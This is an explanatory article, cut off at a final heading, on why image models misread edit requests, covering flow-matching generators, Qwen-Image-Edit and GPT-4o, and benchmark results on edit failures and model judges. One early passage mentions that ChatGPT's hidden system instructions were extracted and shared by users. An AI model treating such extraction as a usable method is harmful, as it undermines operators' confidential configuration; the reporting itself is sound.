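# Why image models misread requested edits, and what it costs to redo part of a picture

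## What happens when someone asks an image model to change a picture?

An image model is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description. Most current ones can also take a picture and a written request, and return an altered version. The original picture is called the source image, and changing it by written request, without marking a region by hand, is called instruction-based editing. The model draws a new picture that is meant to match the source image everywhere except at the requested change. This resembles retouching in photo software mainly in its result, because retouching alters only the pixels a person selects.

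In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people create more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's models. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reported that users of Google's Nano Banana models had made more than 50 billion pictures by May. Neither figure separates edits from pictures made from scratch.

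The same Google researchers studied how people get the picture they want. They sampled 2.1 million conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, from the first quarter of 2026 and used software to label the text of the requests. In conversations about social and viral pictures, "full reprompts", where the user discards the result and generates again from nearly the same prompt, were about twice as common as "simple iterations" such as "make it slightly darker". It is unclear whether these users were giving up on small corrections, since someone may start over just to see another version. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues had only the requests, not the resulting pictures. Even in the ten countries where starting over was most frequent, it occurred in only roughly 17 to 21 percent of conversations.

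In an invented example, someone has a picture of a kitchen with a wall clock that looks too big. They type "make the clock smaller", and the model returns the kitchen with a bare wall and no clock. The request was for a local edit, a change meant to affect one object or area and leave the rest as it was. A human retoucher would be unlikely to misread it. Following the request through the system helps show how a model can.

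In a chat product, the request usually goes first to the language model that holds the conversation, which may reword it before passing it on. OpenAI tells developers that its chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" when it calls the image tool. xAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes a similar arrangement, in which the chat model writes the prompt for the image model. So if a user types "make the clock smaller", the image model might instead receive "reduce the size of the round wall clock above the stove, keep everything else the same". That is probably an improvement, but rewording can also misstate the request. Developers can skip this stage and send their text straight to the image model, as OpenAI's *Image generation* explains.

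Next, an encoder (a network that converts text, or text and pictures together, into lists of numbers) processes the request, and an image generator draws a picture guided by those numbers. Depending on the product, the generator gets either just a new description or the source image as well.

### Writing a new prompt and starting over

In the chat products of 2023 and 2024, a request to change a picture usually led to a new prompt and a new picture. The best-documented case is ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model at the time. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, inspected the messages his browser exchanged with ChatGPT and could see the prompts and seeds that ChatGPT sent to DALL-E. He also quoted ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which Dustin Miller had extracted and shared and which Willison then reproduced for himself. They described the image tool as "Create images from a text-only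 prompt", and the tool accepted a size, a list of prompts and, optionally, a list of seeds, but not a picture. When a user asked for a modification, ChatGPT was instructed to work the suggestion into the earlier prompts and resend them. Someone replying in the OpenAI forum thread *Im creating images and chatgpt 4.0 changes them* wrote that ChatGPT could not update an existing image, or even see the one it had just requested.

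For the kitchen, DALL-E 3 would have received a caption like "a sunny kitchen with white cupboards and a small clock on the wall" and drawn a kitchen to match. The caption doesn't mention the original kitchen's tile pattern, the angle of its kettle or the width of its window, so the generator would have had to make those up again.

In *Prompting the E-Brushes*, Mei (2024) asked ChatGPT for a picture of an American man, then for increasingly American versions. "The entire picture changes," Mei writes after the first revision. Over the series, the composition changed, as did the man's build, age and even race, although Mei was only adjusting how American he looked. Mei chose these few examples to support a copyright argument that users put real work into steering these tools, so they don't show how often such unrequested changes occur, but they are what we would expect from the mechanism.

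A partial remedy was to reuse the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a drawing starts. The same seed with a slightly altered prompt could give a similar picture. Willison tried this with a picture of two Muppet-style animals at a motor race, asking for bow ties on both. To his surprise, the new picture came out very close to the old one, but the boats in the background had shifted and a top hat had appeared that he hadn't asked for. DALL-E 3 never received the earlier picture, so the resemblance came from the shared noise and the nearly identical text.

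In April 2024, OpenAI added a selection tool. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 3 gets a text-based image editor inside ChatGPT* (2024), users could brush over part of a picture and describe the change they wanted there. The marked area is called a mask, and it defines which pixels may change. In partial regeneration, the model redraws only that area and keeps the rest of the picture.

### Drawing with the source image as an input

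On 25 March 2025 OpenAI made a different generator the default in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it could "take images as inputs and transform them". This generator can refer to the source image as it draws the new picture, so it no longer depends on a written description of the tiles and the kettle.

The older route is still in use. OpenAI's image tool has a setting called "action" with three values: "generate" forces a new picture, "edit" forces a change to an existing one, and the default, "auto", leaves the choice to the model. xAI's tool has the same three values. Under the default, a request about the clock may lead to an edit or to an entirely new picture of the kitchen, and the user doesn't directly control which.

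Commercial companies publish little about how their generators use a source image, but the Qwen team at Alibaba publishes a good deal, which makes its Qwen-Image-Edit a usable example. The model was released in August 2025 and is openly downloadable (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image-Edit*). It is one of the diffusion and flow-matching models, which produce pictures by gradually turning noise into an image.

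### How noise becomes a picture

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds a little over three million numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Processing all of them repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so many image models work on a compressed form called a latent. A network called an autoencoder does the compressing. One half turns a picture into a latent, and the other half turns a latent back into pixels, with some loss. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the model underneath Qwen-Image-Edit. That model's autoencoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at each position. The kitchen picture becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions, with about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. A clock 80 pixels across covers about ten by ten positions on that grid.

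The generator learns to produce latents by a method called flow matching. Take the latent of a real picture, $x_0$, and a latent-sized block of pure random noise, $x_1$. Mix them in proportions set by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = t\,x_0 + (1-t)\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is all noise and at $t=1$ it is the picture. The straight path from one to the other has a constant direction, or velocity:

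$$v = x_0 - x_1$$

During training, the network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the encoded request, and estimates $v$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true value, over a huge number of pictures and noise samples.

To draw a new picture, the sampler starts with fresh noise, uses the network to compute the velocity, moves a small way in that direction and repeats. Suppose one number in the latent starts at −0.4 and has to end at 1.2. Its velocity is 1.6, so the first of fifty equal steps adds 0.032. Every position in the grid is updated this way at the same time. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

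Although the path is straight, the model follows it in small steps because when drawing, unlike in training, it has no $x_0$ to aim at. A network trained on squared error tends towards the average of all the pictures that would fit the request and the current mixture. At the start, when the mixture is pure noise, that average is a blur. A small step towards it rules out some of the candidates, so the next estimate can be sharper. Roughly speaking, the layout of the kitchen settles early and the numerals on the clock late.

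Older diffusion models use the same method with somewhat different arithmetic. They learn to estimate the noise in a corrupted picture and remove it a little at a time. The number of steps varies. Qwen's example code for Qwen-Image-Edit uses 50. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the successor model trained to imitate the full 40-step process in only 4 steps, with results the Qwen team calls visually comparable.

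### How the source image and the instruction enter together

None of this yet involves a source image. Qwen-Image-Edit feeds it in twice, by separate paths.

One path handles meaning. The source image and the instruction go together into Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures). It outputs numbers representing what is in the picture and what the user wants done. For the kitchen, these should capture that a clock hangs on the wall and that "smaller" applies to it. A fixed text before the request contains instructions to describe the key features of the input, explain how the user's instruction should alter them, and then produce "a new image" that meets the user's requirements, "maintaining consistency with the original input where appropriate".

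The other path carries the source image's appearance. The autoencoder compresses the image into a latent, which retains the exact colour of the cupboards and the grain of the table far better than a summary of the scene could. The generator receives this latent alongside the noisy latent of the new picture, with a label on each position to tell the two pictures apart. The generator is a transformer, a type of network in which the calculation at each position can draw on every other position, so a patch of wall in the new picture can take information from the same patch in the source, from the clock, or from the word "smaller". The new picture starts as noise, and the generator uses the source image as a reference while drawing it.

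According to the Qwen team, the meaning path makes the model follow instructions better and the appearance path makes it more faithful to the source image. The technical report offers this as an observation, without figures. *DuET* (2026) measured a related effect by removing the source image from an editing model for part of the drawing process. With both the source image and the instruction, edits scored 7.91 for matching the request and 7.65 for visual quality. When the source image was removed early and only the instruction remained, the score for matching fell as low as 0.61, even though visual quality reached 8.38 in some settings. An instruction such as "make the clock smaller" names the change but doesn't describe the rest of the kitchen. This is also why ChatGPT had to write a full caption each time when it used DALL-E 3. When *DuET* kept the source image and replaced the instruction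 with a description of the finished scene, the scores rose to 8.14 and 8.18, so apparently even a model that has the picture does better when the text describes the result.

Users can partly adjust the balance between these influences through guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the output follows the text or the source image. Qwen's example code applies guidance to the text and sets it to 4. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the instruction and one with a blank in its place, and the sampler adds four times the difference between them to the blank estimate.

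The design has changed since August 2025 but is still recognizable. Qwen-Image-2.0, from May 2026, has a newer vision-language model and an autoencoder that shrinks each side by a factor of sixteen but keeps 64 numbers per position, so the latent is the same total size as before. It also has a prompt-rewriting model, trained to elaborate on requests for new pictures but to follow edit instructions faithfully. By October, a comparison in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) included Qwen-Image-3.0.

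### Pictures as sequences of tokens

The generator that ChatGPT adopted in March 2025 works differently, at least in part. OpenAI (2025) calls it autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces a sequence of tokens, small units drawn from a large set, and each token depends on everything before it. Chatbots write text this way. In image generation, the tokens represent pieces of an image, and what comes before each one can include the user's words, the source image and the part of the new picture generated so far. A diffusion or flow-matching model instead works on the whole picture at every step.

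Little else is publicly known about how GPT-4o generates images. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, found no definitive evidence about the architecture and declined to speculate. One clue is a sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) of a whiteboard with "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels" scribbled on it. The newsletter Interconnects reported a similar best guess, that the model generates a rough version in patches from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then finishes it. If so, GPT-4o combines the two families of model rather than belonging to just one.

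### Nothing carries over by default

The generator's family makes little difference to the kitchen wall, because neither process, as described, copies the untouched pixels of the source image into the result. In Qwen-Image-Edit, every position of the new latent starts as noise, and the autoencoder produces every pixel the user gets back. An autoregressive model generates every token of the new picture.

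Qwen's page for the model distinguishes two kinds of edit. Semantic editing, such as turning an object around or changing the style, may alter pixels all over the picture. Appearance editing, such as adding or removing an element, requires all other regions to "remain completely unchanged". Shrinking a clock is an appearance edit. But the requirement is a goal that the model learns to approach through training. The team trained Qwen-Image-2.0 on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, and later rewarded it for keeping the layout and structure of unmodified regions consistent with the source image. A model trained this way tends strongly to redraw the wall as it was, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

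OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at editing only what the user asked for. The announcement illustrates this with videos but gives no measurements. Users sometimes find that a model fails to preserve what they wanted kept. In the forum thread *How to preserve images during edits?*, someone describes supplying a screenshot of a room in a game and asking for better looks and morning light with the layout unchanged. They say they got a different room: "A cafeteria becomes a different cafeteria." This is one person's complaint, and the request invited a good deal of redrawing.

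A mask can restrict the model if the system enforces it, but not every selection tool does. *Images in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the current product, warns that edits "may extend beyond the area you selected", so there the selection works more like a strong hint. The person who typed "make the clock smaller" selected nothing, so unless something else restricts the model, it redraws the whole picture, including the wall and the kettle.

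## In what ways do edits go wrong, and how often?

Since the model redraws the whole picture, a request about the clock can go wrong at the clock, somewhere else in the kitchen, or both. These are the main possibilities when someone types "make the clock smaller":

| Failure | What the user gets back |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | The clock is the same size as before. |
| The wrong object changes | The clock stays as it was, and a round plate on the shelf shrinks. |
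| The wrong operation | The clock is gone, or a second, smaller clock hangs beside it, or a calendar hangs in its place. |
| The wrong amount | The clock shrinks too little to notice, or to the size of a coin. |
| The target loses details it should keep | The clock is smaller, but its Roman numerals have turned into dots. |
| Other parts change | The clock is right, but the tiles have a new pattern. |

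One picture can show several of these failures at once. Under-editing means that nothing changes or the change is too slight. Over-editing means that the change is too strong, the target loses its details, or other parts of the picture change. Neither term fits the bare wall very well, because the model changed the right object in the wrong way, though it may have left everything else alone.

Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how often edits fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of pictures and requests that they run through many models and then score. Five recent benchmarks cover most of the failures in the table. Each sorts and scores failures differently, so a 50 on one can't be compared with a 50 on another. Their results cover models from about 2023 to the first half of 2026, and none includes newer products such as ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Qwen-Image-3.0.

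### Small objects

*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,889 edits of small objects in crowded scenes. The abstract gives the targets' size as 1 to 10 percent of the picture, but in the paper's size distribution most take up less than 1 percent. The kitchen clock, at 80 pixels across, takes up about 0.6 percent, so it would be a typical target.

The pictures came from tests of whether vision-language models can find small things. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the test questions into edit requests, and people then checked the results. For example, a question about the colour of a woman's scarf might become a request to change that colour.

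Each edit gets one of four labels for how well the model carried out the request:

- Localization failure means that the target is effectively as it was, either because the model did nothing or because it changed something else. This label therefore merges the top two rows of the table above.
- Wrong action means that the model found the target but did something other than what the request specified.
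- Over-modification means that the model made the requested change but also altered features of the target that it should have kept. In one example a red bus duly turned yellow, but the lettering on its windows changed too.
- Flawless execution means that the model made the change and kept everything else about the target.

A separate four-step scale covers the rest of the picture, from perfect consistency down to a scene that has become a different place.

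Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored highest for carrying out the request, with 49 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 45 and Qwen-Image-Edit 17. The published numbers fit a conversion that gives 0 for a localization failure, 33 for a wrong action, 67 for over-modification and 100 for a flawless edit, so the 49 is not the share of attempts that did what was asked. Under that conversion, a model that over-modified every target would score 67, well above the best model tested. The overall average also gives each type of edit the same weight, although the set has 699 colour changes and only 24 changes of number. Weighted by the number of examples, Gemini-3-Pro's score is about 54.

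The labels are more informative than the averages because the models fail in different ways. Qwen-Image-Edit, OmniGen2 and several other open models mostly failed to find the target. Gemini-3-Pro and Step1X-Edit usually found it but often changed too much about it. GPT-Image-1's most characteristic error was performing the wrong action. Even strong models have trouble finding the target. When Hong and colleagues needed correct example edits for their benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro missed the target in the full picture so often that they cut out the area around it, had the model edit the cut-out, and pasted the result back.

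All ten models scored higher at removing a small object than at recolouring one, with average scores of 47 for removal and 32 for colour. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a removed object has no details left to lose, and the rules don't count the accidental deletion of a neighbouring object as over-modification. But removal is also easier for the models, because removing a clock only requires drawing a plausible stretch of wall, while altering it requires drawing that particular clock again with one thing different.

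### Does anyone count deletions?

The label for wrong action would cover the vanished clock. The scoring rules give a very similar example, in which a model removes an object it was asked to recolour. But the label also covers turning an object green instead of red, replacing it with something else, and leaving the wrong number of objects. Hong and colleagues don't break the label down, so their results don't show how many of GPT-Image-1's wrong actions were deletions. They also note that their benchmark doesn't test moving, resizing or rotating objects.

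The published results of the other four benchmarks don't separately count cases where a model deleted something the user asked it to alter, as in the kitchen example. We know that current models sometimes make the wrong change to the right object, but we can't tell from these benchmarks how often that change is a deletion.

### Resizing and moving

The closest thing to a score for the clock request comes from *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), which reports results for 29 models on 2,388 tasks of 36 types. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the edits from 1 to 5. One of the types combines changes of colour with changes of size:

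| Model | Colour and size | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 4.39 | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 4.22 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 3.88 | 4.41 | 4.37 |
| Wan2.7-Image | 3.75 | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.29 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 3.94 | 3.61 | 4.18 |

The first four are commercial models available only through a company's service, and all of them did worse on colour and size than on removing or replacing an object. The last two are openly downloadable, and FLUX.2 Dev is an exception because it did worse on removal. Colour is often among the easier changes in other tests, so size may be lowering the combined score, but the published results don't separate the two.

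Moving things is harder still for most of these models. Nano Banana Pro scored 4.03 for moving an object and 4.22 for swapping two objects, while Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 3.59 and 2.32. Their overall scores are far apart, at 3.99 and 2.69, but most of the gap comes from harder tasks such as visual puzzles, chemistry and instructions written onto the picture. On ordinary edits, they averaged 4.51 and 4.24.

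*CompBench*, by Jia, Huang and colleagues, tested 15 models on more than 3,000 edits of nine kinds. Its pictures were more crowded, with nearly 14 objects in each on average. People rated some of the results from 0 to 10. The best model at moving an object, ByteDance's Bagel, scored 6.2. Qwen-Image-Edit was the best at changing the viewpoint, also with 6.2, while most of the older models scored below 1 on that task.

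Their analysis separates failures of understanding from failures of drawing. Models that read the request with only a simple text encoder often ignored it or edited the wrong object. Models with a built-in vision-language model did better, but in crowded scenes the drawing part could let the change spill into the background even when the language part had identified the right target. When asked to change an action or a viewpoint, the models often drew distorted shapes. So a wrong picture doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the request; it may have identified the right clock to shrink but failed to shrink it cleanly.

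### Changing a feature or replacing the object

An edit can change one feature of an object, such as painting a clock red, or replace the object, such as swapping the clock for a calendar. *Omni IIE Bench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of edit on the same pictures. It describes them as differing in semantic scale, meaning how much the edit changes what the picture shows. Painting the clock would be a small change, and replacing it would be a large one.

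Their test has 1,725 single edits and eight models. For each request, GPT-4o wrote one to three questions with known answers, and then checked them against the edited picture. An edit passed only if every answer came out right, so these figures are real pass rates:

| Model | Changing a feature | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 78% | 71% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 72% | 55% |
| Step1X-Edit | 65% | 51% |
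| ICEdit | 55% | 36% |
| HQ-Edit | 42% | 22% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 40% | 23% |
| HIVE | 30% | 22% |
| MGIE | 8% | 6% |

Every model did worse on the larger change, and even the best one failed on more than a fifth of the smaller changes. Yang and colleagues first had Nano Banana carry out each edit, and kept only the requests where human reviewers gave its picture full marks. About 36 percent of the candidates passed both this review and a later check by professional designers. The remaining requests are probably easier than an unfiltered set, so failure rates for requests in general may be higher.

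These results seem to conflict with the scores in the previous section, where the commercial models did better at replacement than at changing colour or size. The two tests used different models and measured different things. The questions from GPT-4o check whether the requested change is there, but not whether the clock kept its numerals. A test that also takes off marks for lost details will penalize alterations more than replacements, because only alterations require the model to preserve most of the object.

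### Which operations fail most

Edits go wrong most clearly when they change the number of objects. No model scored above 18 out of 100 for changing the number of small objects. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing*, found the same weakness with larger objects. Their benchmark, I2EBench2.0, has more than 2,000 pictures and 16 types of single edit, and they report results for ten models. They scored most of the edits that involve particular objects by having GPT-4V answer a question about the edited picture. After a request to add a cat to a shoe rack, for example, the question was how many cats were on the rack, and the right answer was one.

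The strongest model in that comparison, Qwen-Image, succeeded on 65 percent of counting requests, 78 percent of removals, 83 percent of colour changes, 88 percent of replacements and 96 percent of background changes. FLUX.1 Kontext succeeded on 50 percent of counting requests and 65 percent of removals. Ma and colleagues conclude that counting and removal are among the hardest operations for the models as a group, while changing a background or colour is relatively easy.

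Beyond counting, I don't think a single ranking of operations would mean much.

Removal looks hard in this test but comparatively easy in the test on small objects, partly because of the questions used to score the edits. GPT-4V judged a replacement only by whether the new object was present. A model asked to replace a clock with a calendar could therefore pass by adding the calendar beside the clock.

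The wording and language of a request can also affect how well a model edits. Ma and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase their requests, most of which followed set patterns such as "remove … from the image". After rephrasing, the pass rate for removal fell from 66 to 22 percent for InstructDiffusion and from 25 to 7 percent for InstructPix2Pix. Qwen-Image, which reads the request with a much stronger language model, fell only from 78 to 74 percent. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, FLUX.1 Kontext's score for colour and size was 3.01 with English requests and 1.74 with Chinese ones, while the leading models scored about the same in both languages.

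Language models wrote or reworked most of the requests in these five benchmarks, and people selected and corrected them so that each would be clear and possible to carry out. That makes the scoring fairer, but it removes much of what makes real requests difficult. A user editing a kitchen picture may not say which clock to shrink, how much smaller to make it, or what should fill the space around it. The rates above are best read as failure rates for clear requests. They don't directly give the share of users who are disappointed, because nobody in the benchmarks was trying to get a picture they wanted.

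### A model that does nothing can score well

In a local edit, the model should make the requested change and leave the rest of the picture alone, but the easiest way to leave the rest alone is to not make the change at all.

Yang and colleagues found that MGIE, an editing model from 2023, produced pictures almost identical to the originals and passed on only 7 percent of all single edits. Yet its backgrounds were the second closest of the eight models to those in the reference edits, as measured by LPIPS, a score of visual difference where lower is better. MGIE scored 0.294, against 0.327 for Qwen-Image-Edit, which passed on 74 percent of the edits. A model that changes very little can still score well when the measures are averaged. MGIE's overall score was 0.520, ahead of HQ-Edit's 0.457, although HQ-Edit carried out more than four times as many requests.

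The same thing happens in I2EBench2.0. Ma and colleagues measure preservation by painting the target area white in both the source image and the result, then calculating how similar the remaining parts are. An untouched copy of the source image would score a perfect 100. InstructEdit scored highest of the ten models, at 77, but it passed only 5 percent of the tests for removals, 4 percent for replacements and 4 percent for colour changes.

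A model that carries out fewer requests is sometimes preferable if it leaves the rest of the picture intact. In the test on small objects, GPT-Image-1 scored 45 for carrying out requests, compared with 36 for Bagel-Think, a version of Bagel that reasons before it draws. But Bagel-Think scored 86 for keeping the rest of the picture intact, and GPT-Image-1 scored only 35. Hong and colleagues attribute this to GPT-Image-1 tending to change other things when it can't find the target, while Bagel-Think tends to leave the picture alone. They prefer leaving it alone, which is probably better for someone making a long series of edits but doesn't help someone who only wanted a smaller clock.

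One remedy is to make a complete failure on any part count as a complete failure. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* does this with three scores from 1 to 5, for following the instruction ($I$), for visual consistency ($C$) and for visual quality ($Q$). If the lowest of the three is 1, the overall score is 1. Otherwise, for ordinary edits, it is a weighted geometric mean:

$$S = I^{0.4} \times C^{0.4} \times Q^{0.2}$$

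If the model returns the kitchen unchanged, it might score 1 for the instruction and 5 for each of the other two. A plain average would be 3.67, but the rule gives 1. If the clock shrinks correctly but some of the tiles change, the scores might be 5, 3 and 4, for an overall result of about 3.9.

### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these figures depend on a model judge, a vision-language model that scores edits in place of a person. The judge usually receives the source image, the request, the edited picture and a set of scoring rules. It compares the pictures and produces an explanation with a score or label. Some tests, as described above, use narrower questions with known answers. This makes the scoring less subjective, but the judge then checks only what the questions cover.

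People can judge edits consistently when the rules are clear. Four annotators labelled a sample of the edits of small objects. Their agreement was 0.90 on whether the edit carried out the request and 0.92 on whether it preserved the rest of the picture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the same pictures, the labels from Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-4.1 were much less consistent with the human ones.

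The errors the judges missed were mostly small. In one case, the request was to turn a blue dustpan red. The edited picture had a red object in the right place, but it looked more like a snow shovel, its black handle had turned red, and the broom next to it was gone. Both judges rated the edit flawless. In another case, people found several unrequested changes in the background, while Gemini-3-Pro found one and GPT-4.1 found none. This is a serious weakness when studying local edits, because such judges tend to miss changes like altered numerals on a clock.

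Hong and colleagues got better results from the judge by giving it a close-up of the target, which they had marked by hand, or by letting it use tools that zoom in and pick out the differences between two pictures. The close-ups brought its judgments nearest to the human labels, and the scores for small objects reported earlier all come from that method. But a person has to mark every target, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than a product that has to check its own edits.

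Judges also vary with the operation. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and people rate the same kinds of edit from 0 to 10. For changes of action, GPT-4o and the human raters were close on the best models. For requests to move an object, they were sometimes far apart:

| Model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
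| Step1X-Edit | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Qwen-Image-Edit ties with Bagel and is well ahead of Step1X-Edit in GPT-4o's ratings, but human raters put it clearly behind Bagel and about level with Step1X-Edit.

Studies that report good agreement often measure how well a judge ranks models, which is easier than judging individual edits. Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.85 between their automatic rankings of models and human ones. But their eight models had pass rates from 7 to 74 percent, and a fairly crude judge could put those in roughly the right order while getting many individual edits wrong. Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with a smaller judge from another company, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the rankings stayed much the same. This makes it less likely that the results reflect one judge's peculiarities, but it doesn't rule out shared errors, such as the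 one that two judges from different companies made about the dustpan.

A more demanding test is to show a judge two edits of the same picture and see whether it picks the one people prefer. The second half of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* consists of 2,251 such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, matched the human preference 83 percent of the time on following the instruction but only 60 percent on visual consistency, where no other judge did better. Several weaker judges fell below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, perhaps because a judge gets no credit when it gives both pictures the same score. The pairs were relatively clear cases, since all five annotators had to agree before a pair could stay in the set. The judges would presumably do worse on edits where people hesitate.

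The judge's instructions also affect its scores. With more detailed scoring rules, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall agreement with people rose from 34 to 47 percent on pairs with a single source image. Two benchmarks that use the same judge but different rules may therefore score the same edits differently.

A Google judge may also favour Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the comparison that Google's two Nano Banana models won. In the test on small objects, Gemini-3-Pro was the judge, drew the reference pictures and came first. Neither result shows favouritism, and human ratings of 180 edits correlated well with the judge's scores in the first comparison. But a correlation across many models could hide a modest advantage for one family, so a small lead for a Google model under a Google judge deserves some caution.

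## Why does a request to change an object sometimes remove it?

An editing model was asked to change several apples on a glass plate to one apple, and it returned the plate with no apples. *ReasonEdit* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the failures of its own system, and it closely resembles the missing clock. The system writes a plan before it draws, and here the plan was correct: "Remove all but one apple." The system also reviews its results, and it detected that every apple was gone and marked the edit as a failure. It did not keep a single apple in any of its three attempts. Yin and colleagues blame "the insufficient capability of the generation model".

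Their list also has two failures of a different kind, in which the plan itself was inadequate. When asked to correct the violations in a picture of a man smoking near a "No Smoking" sign, the system planned to remove the cigarette and did so, but left his hand in a smoking pose. When asked to pour water onto dry ice, it planned a small puddle beside the pile and left out the thick fog the water would produce. The review marked both pictures as successes.

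An object can disappear because the system misread the request, or because it interpreted the request correctly but couldn't draw the result. The user may see the same picture in both cases. Rewording the request can correct a misreading, but it does little if the generator can't draw the requested change.

### What planning and checking add

*ReasonEdit* joins a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to an image generator. Yin and colleagues built one version on Step1X-Edit and another on Qwen-Image-Edit. Both editors already used Qwen2.5-VL to encode requests, but their developers had kept it frozen, so training on edits never changed it.

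In a step called thinking, the language model rewrites a loose request as a concrete command. For a slice of bread, it changed "Modify to appear overcooked" to "Change the color of the bread to a dark brown." The model learned this from 200,000 examples, including 50,000 simple requests that needed no rewriting.

In a later step called reflection, the language model uses the source image alone to describe how the finished edit should look. It then checks the new picture against that description. Finally, it considers both pictures and the request together and outputs success, failure, or a further instruction to repair the picture. Yin and colleagues split up the task because such models often make things up when they compare two pictures directly.

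They tested both versions on KRIS-Bench, which has requests that take some knowledge or reasoning to interpret, and on two sets of more ordinary edits, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench. Model judges gave the scores:

| Version | KRIS (of 100) | GEdit (of 10) | ImgEdit (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-based, neither step | 56.33 | 7.24 | 4.22 |
| with thinking | 58.64 | 7.36 | 4.18 |
| with thinking and reflection | 60.93 | 7.58 | 4.40 |
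| Qwen-based, neither step | 58.05 | 7.51 | 4.24 |
| with thinking | 60.81 | 7.61 | 4.27 |
| with thinking and reflection | 61.57 | 7.77 | 4.36 |

Thinking helped most when the request needed interpreting. It made almost no difference on ImgEdit's ordinary edits, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem there. Reflection improved scores on every test, and it helped more than redrawing without feedback. Redrawing raised the Step1X-based version's score from 58.64 to 59.24 at best, while two rounds of reflection raised it to 60.93.

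In another test, they kept the original Step1X-Edit generator and changed only the language model in front of it. The KRIS score rose from 51.59 to 52.41 with an untrained Qwen2.5-VL doing the thinking and reflection, and to 56.24 with the trained one. Because the generator didn't change, some of its earlier failures must have come from poor instructions or uncaught errors. But even the full system remains about 39 points short of a perfect score.

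### When the instruction is already right

In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes wrong when the editor receives a correct instruction. An image model first drew pictures from short prompts, such as one asking for four handbags. An object detector and a colour classifier then checked each picture against its prompt. When a picture failed, a program turned the reason into an edit request, such as "Add two more handbags", along with the target total. The researchers compared these correct requests with ones that Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, wrote from the picture and the prompt.

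The editor repaired 226 of 1,324 faulty pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, when it followed Qwen3-VL's requests, and 512 when it followed the correct ones. Even with the correct requests, 61 percent of the pictures stayed wrong. A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, left almost the same share uncorrected. With pictures from a stronger model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 68 percent stayed wrong. For these two editors, carrying out the requests was a bigger obstacle than getting correct ones.

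Counting was the hardest task, with 38 of 201 pictures repaired. In a smaller sample, drawing a whole new picture fixed as many counting errors as editing did. Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) also found in *ABACUS* that leading editors often produce the wrong number of objects when adding, removing or changing them, and that the problem gets much worse as scenes become more complex and the requested number grows.

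The checks in *LEDGE* are imperfect. One person looked at 100 of the supposed repairs to the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures and confirmed 72, so the editors may have done somewhat worse than reported. Both editors are open models from 2025, and the best commercial editors would probably leave fewer pictures unrepaired.

Even when an instruction is correct, the editor still has to encode it and may lose part of its meaning. The same could happen with the apple plan, because the generator works from numbers computed from the sentence "Remove all but one apple", and the exception in "all but one" could get lost in that step. The system would then have stated the plan correctly while the generator received something closer to "remove all apples". Yin and colleagues don't test for this, so their diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

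*STBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Bagel, a unified model that can both describe pictures and draw them, on 400 edit requests. For each request, Bagel had to describe the intended result and produce the picture. The descriptions and pictures often differed in details such as objects, attributes and positions, according to a model used as a judge. When asked to lean a small bicycle against a wall, Bagel described the bicycle correctly but drew the room without it, which Wang and colleagues call a "generation miss". In another case, Bagel turned a picture of a horse into a watercolour, as requested, but its description didn't mention watercolour. A model's description of an edit is therefore weak evidence of what its generator will draw.

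### Words that get lost in the encoder

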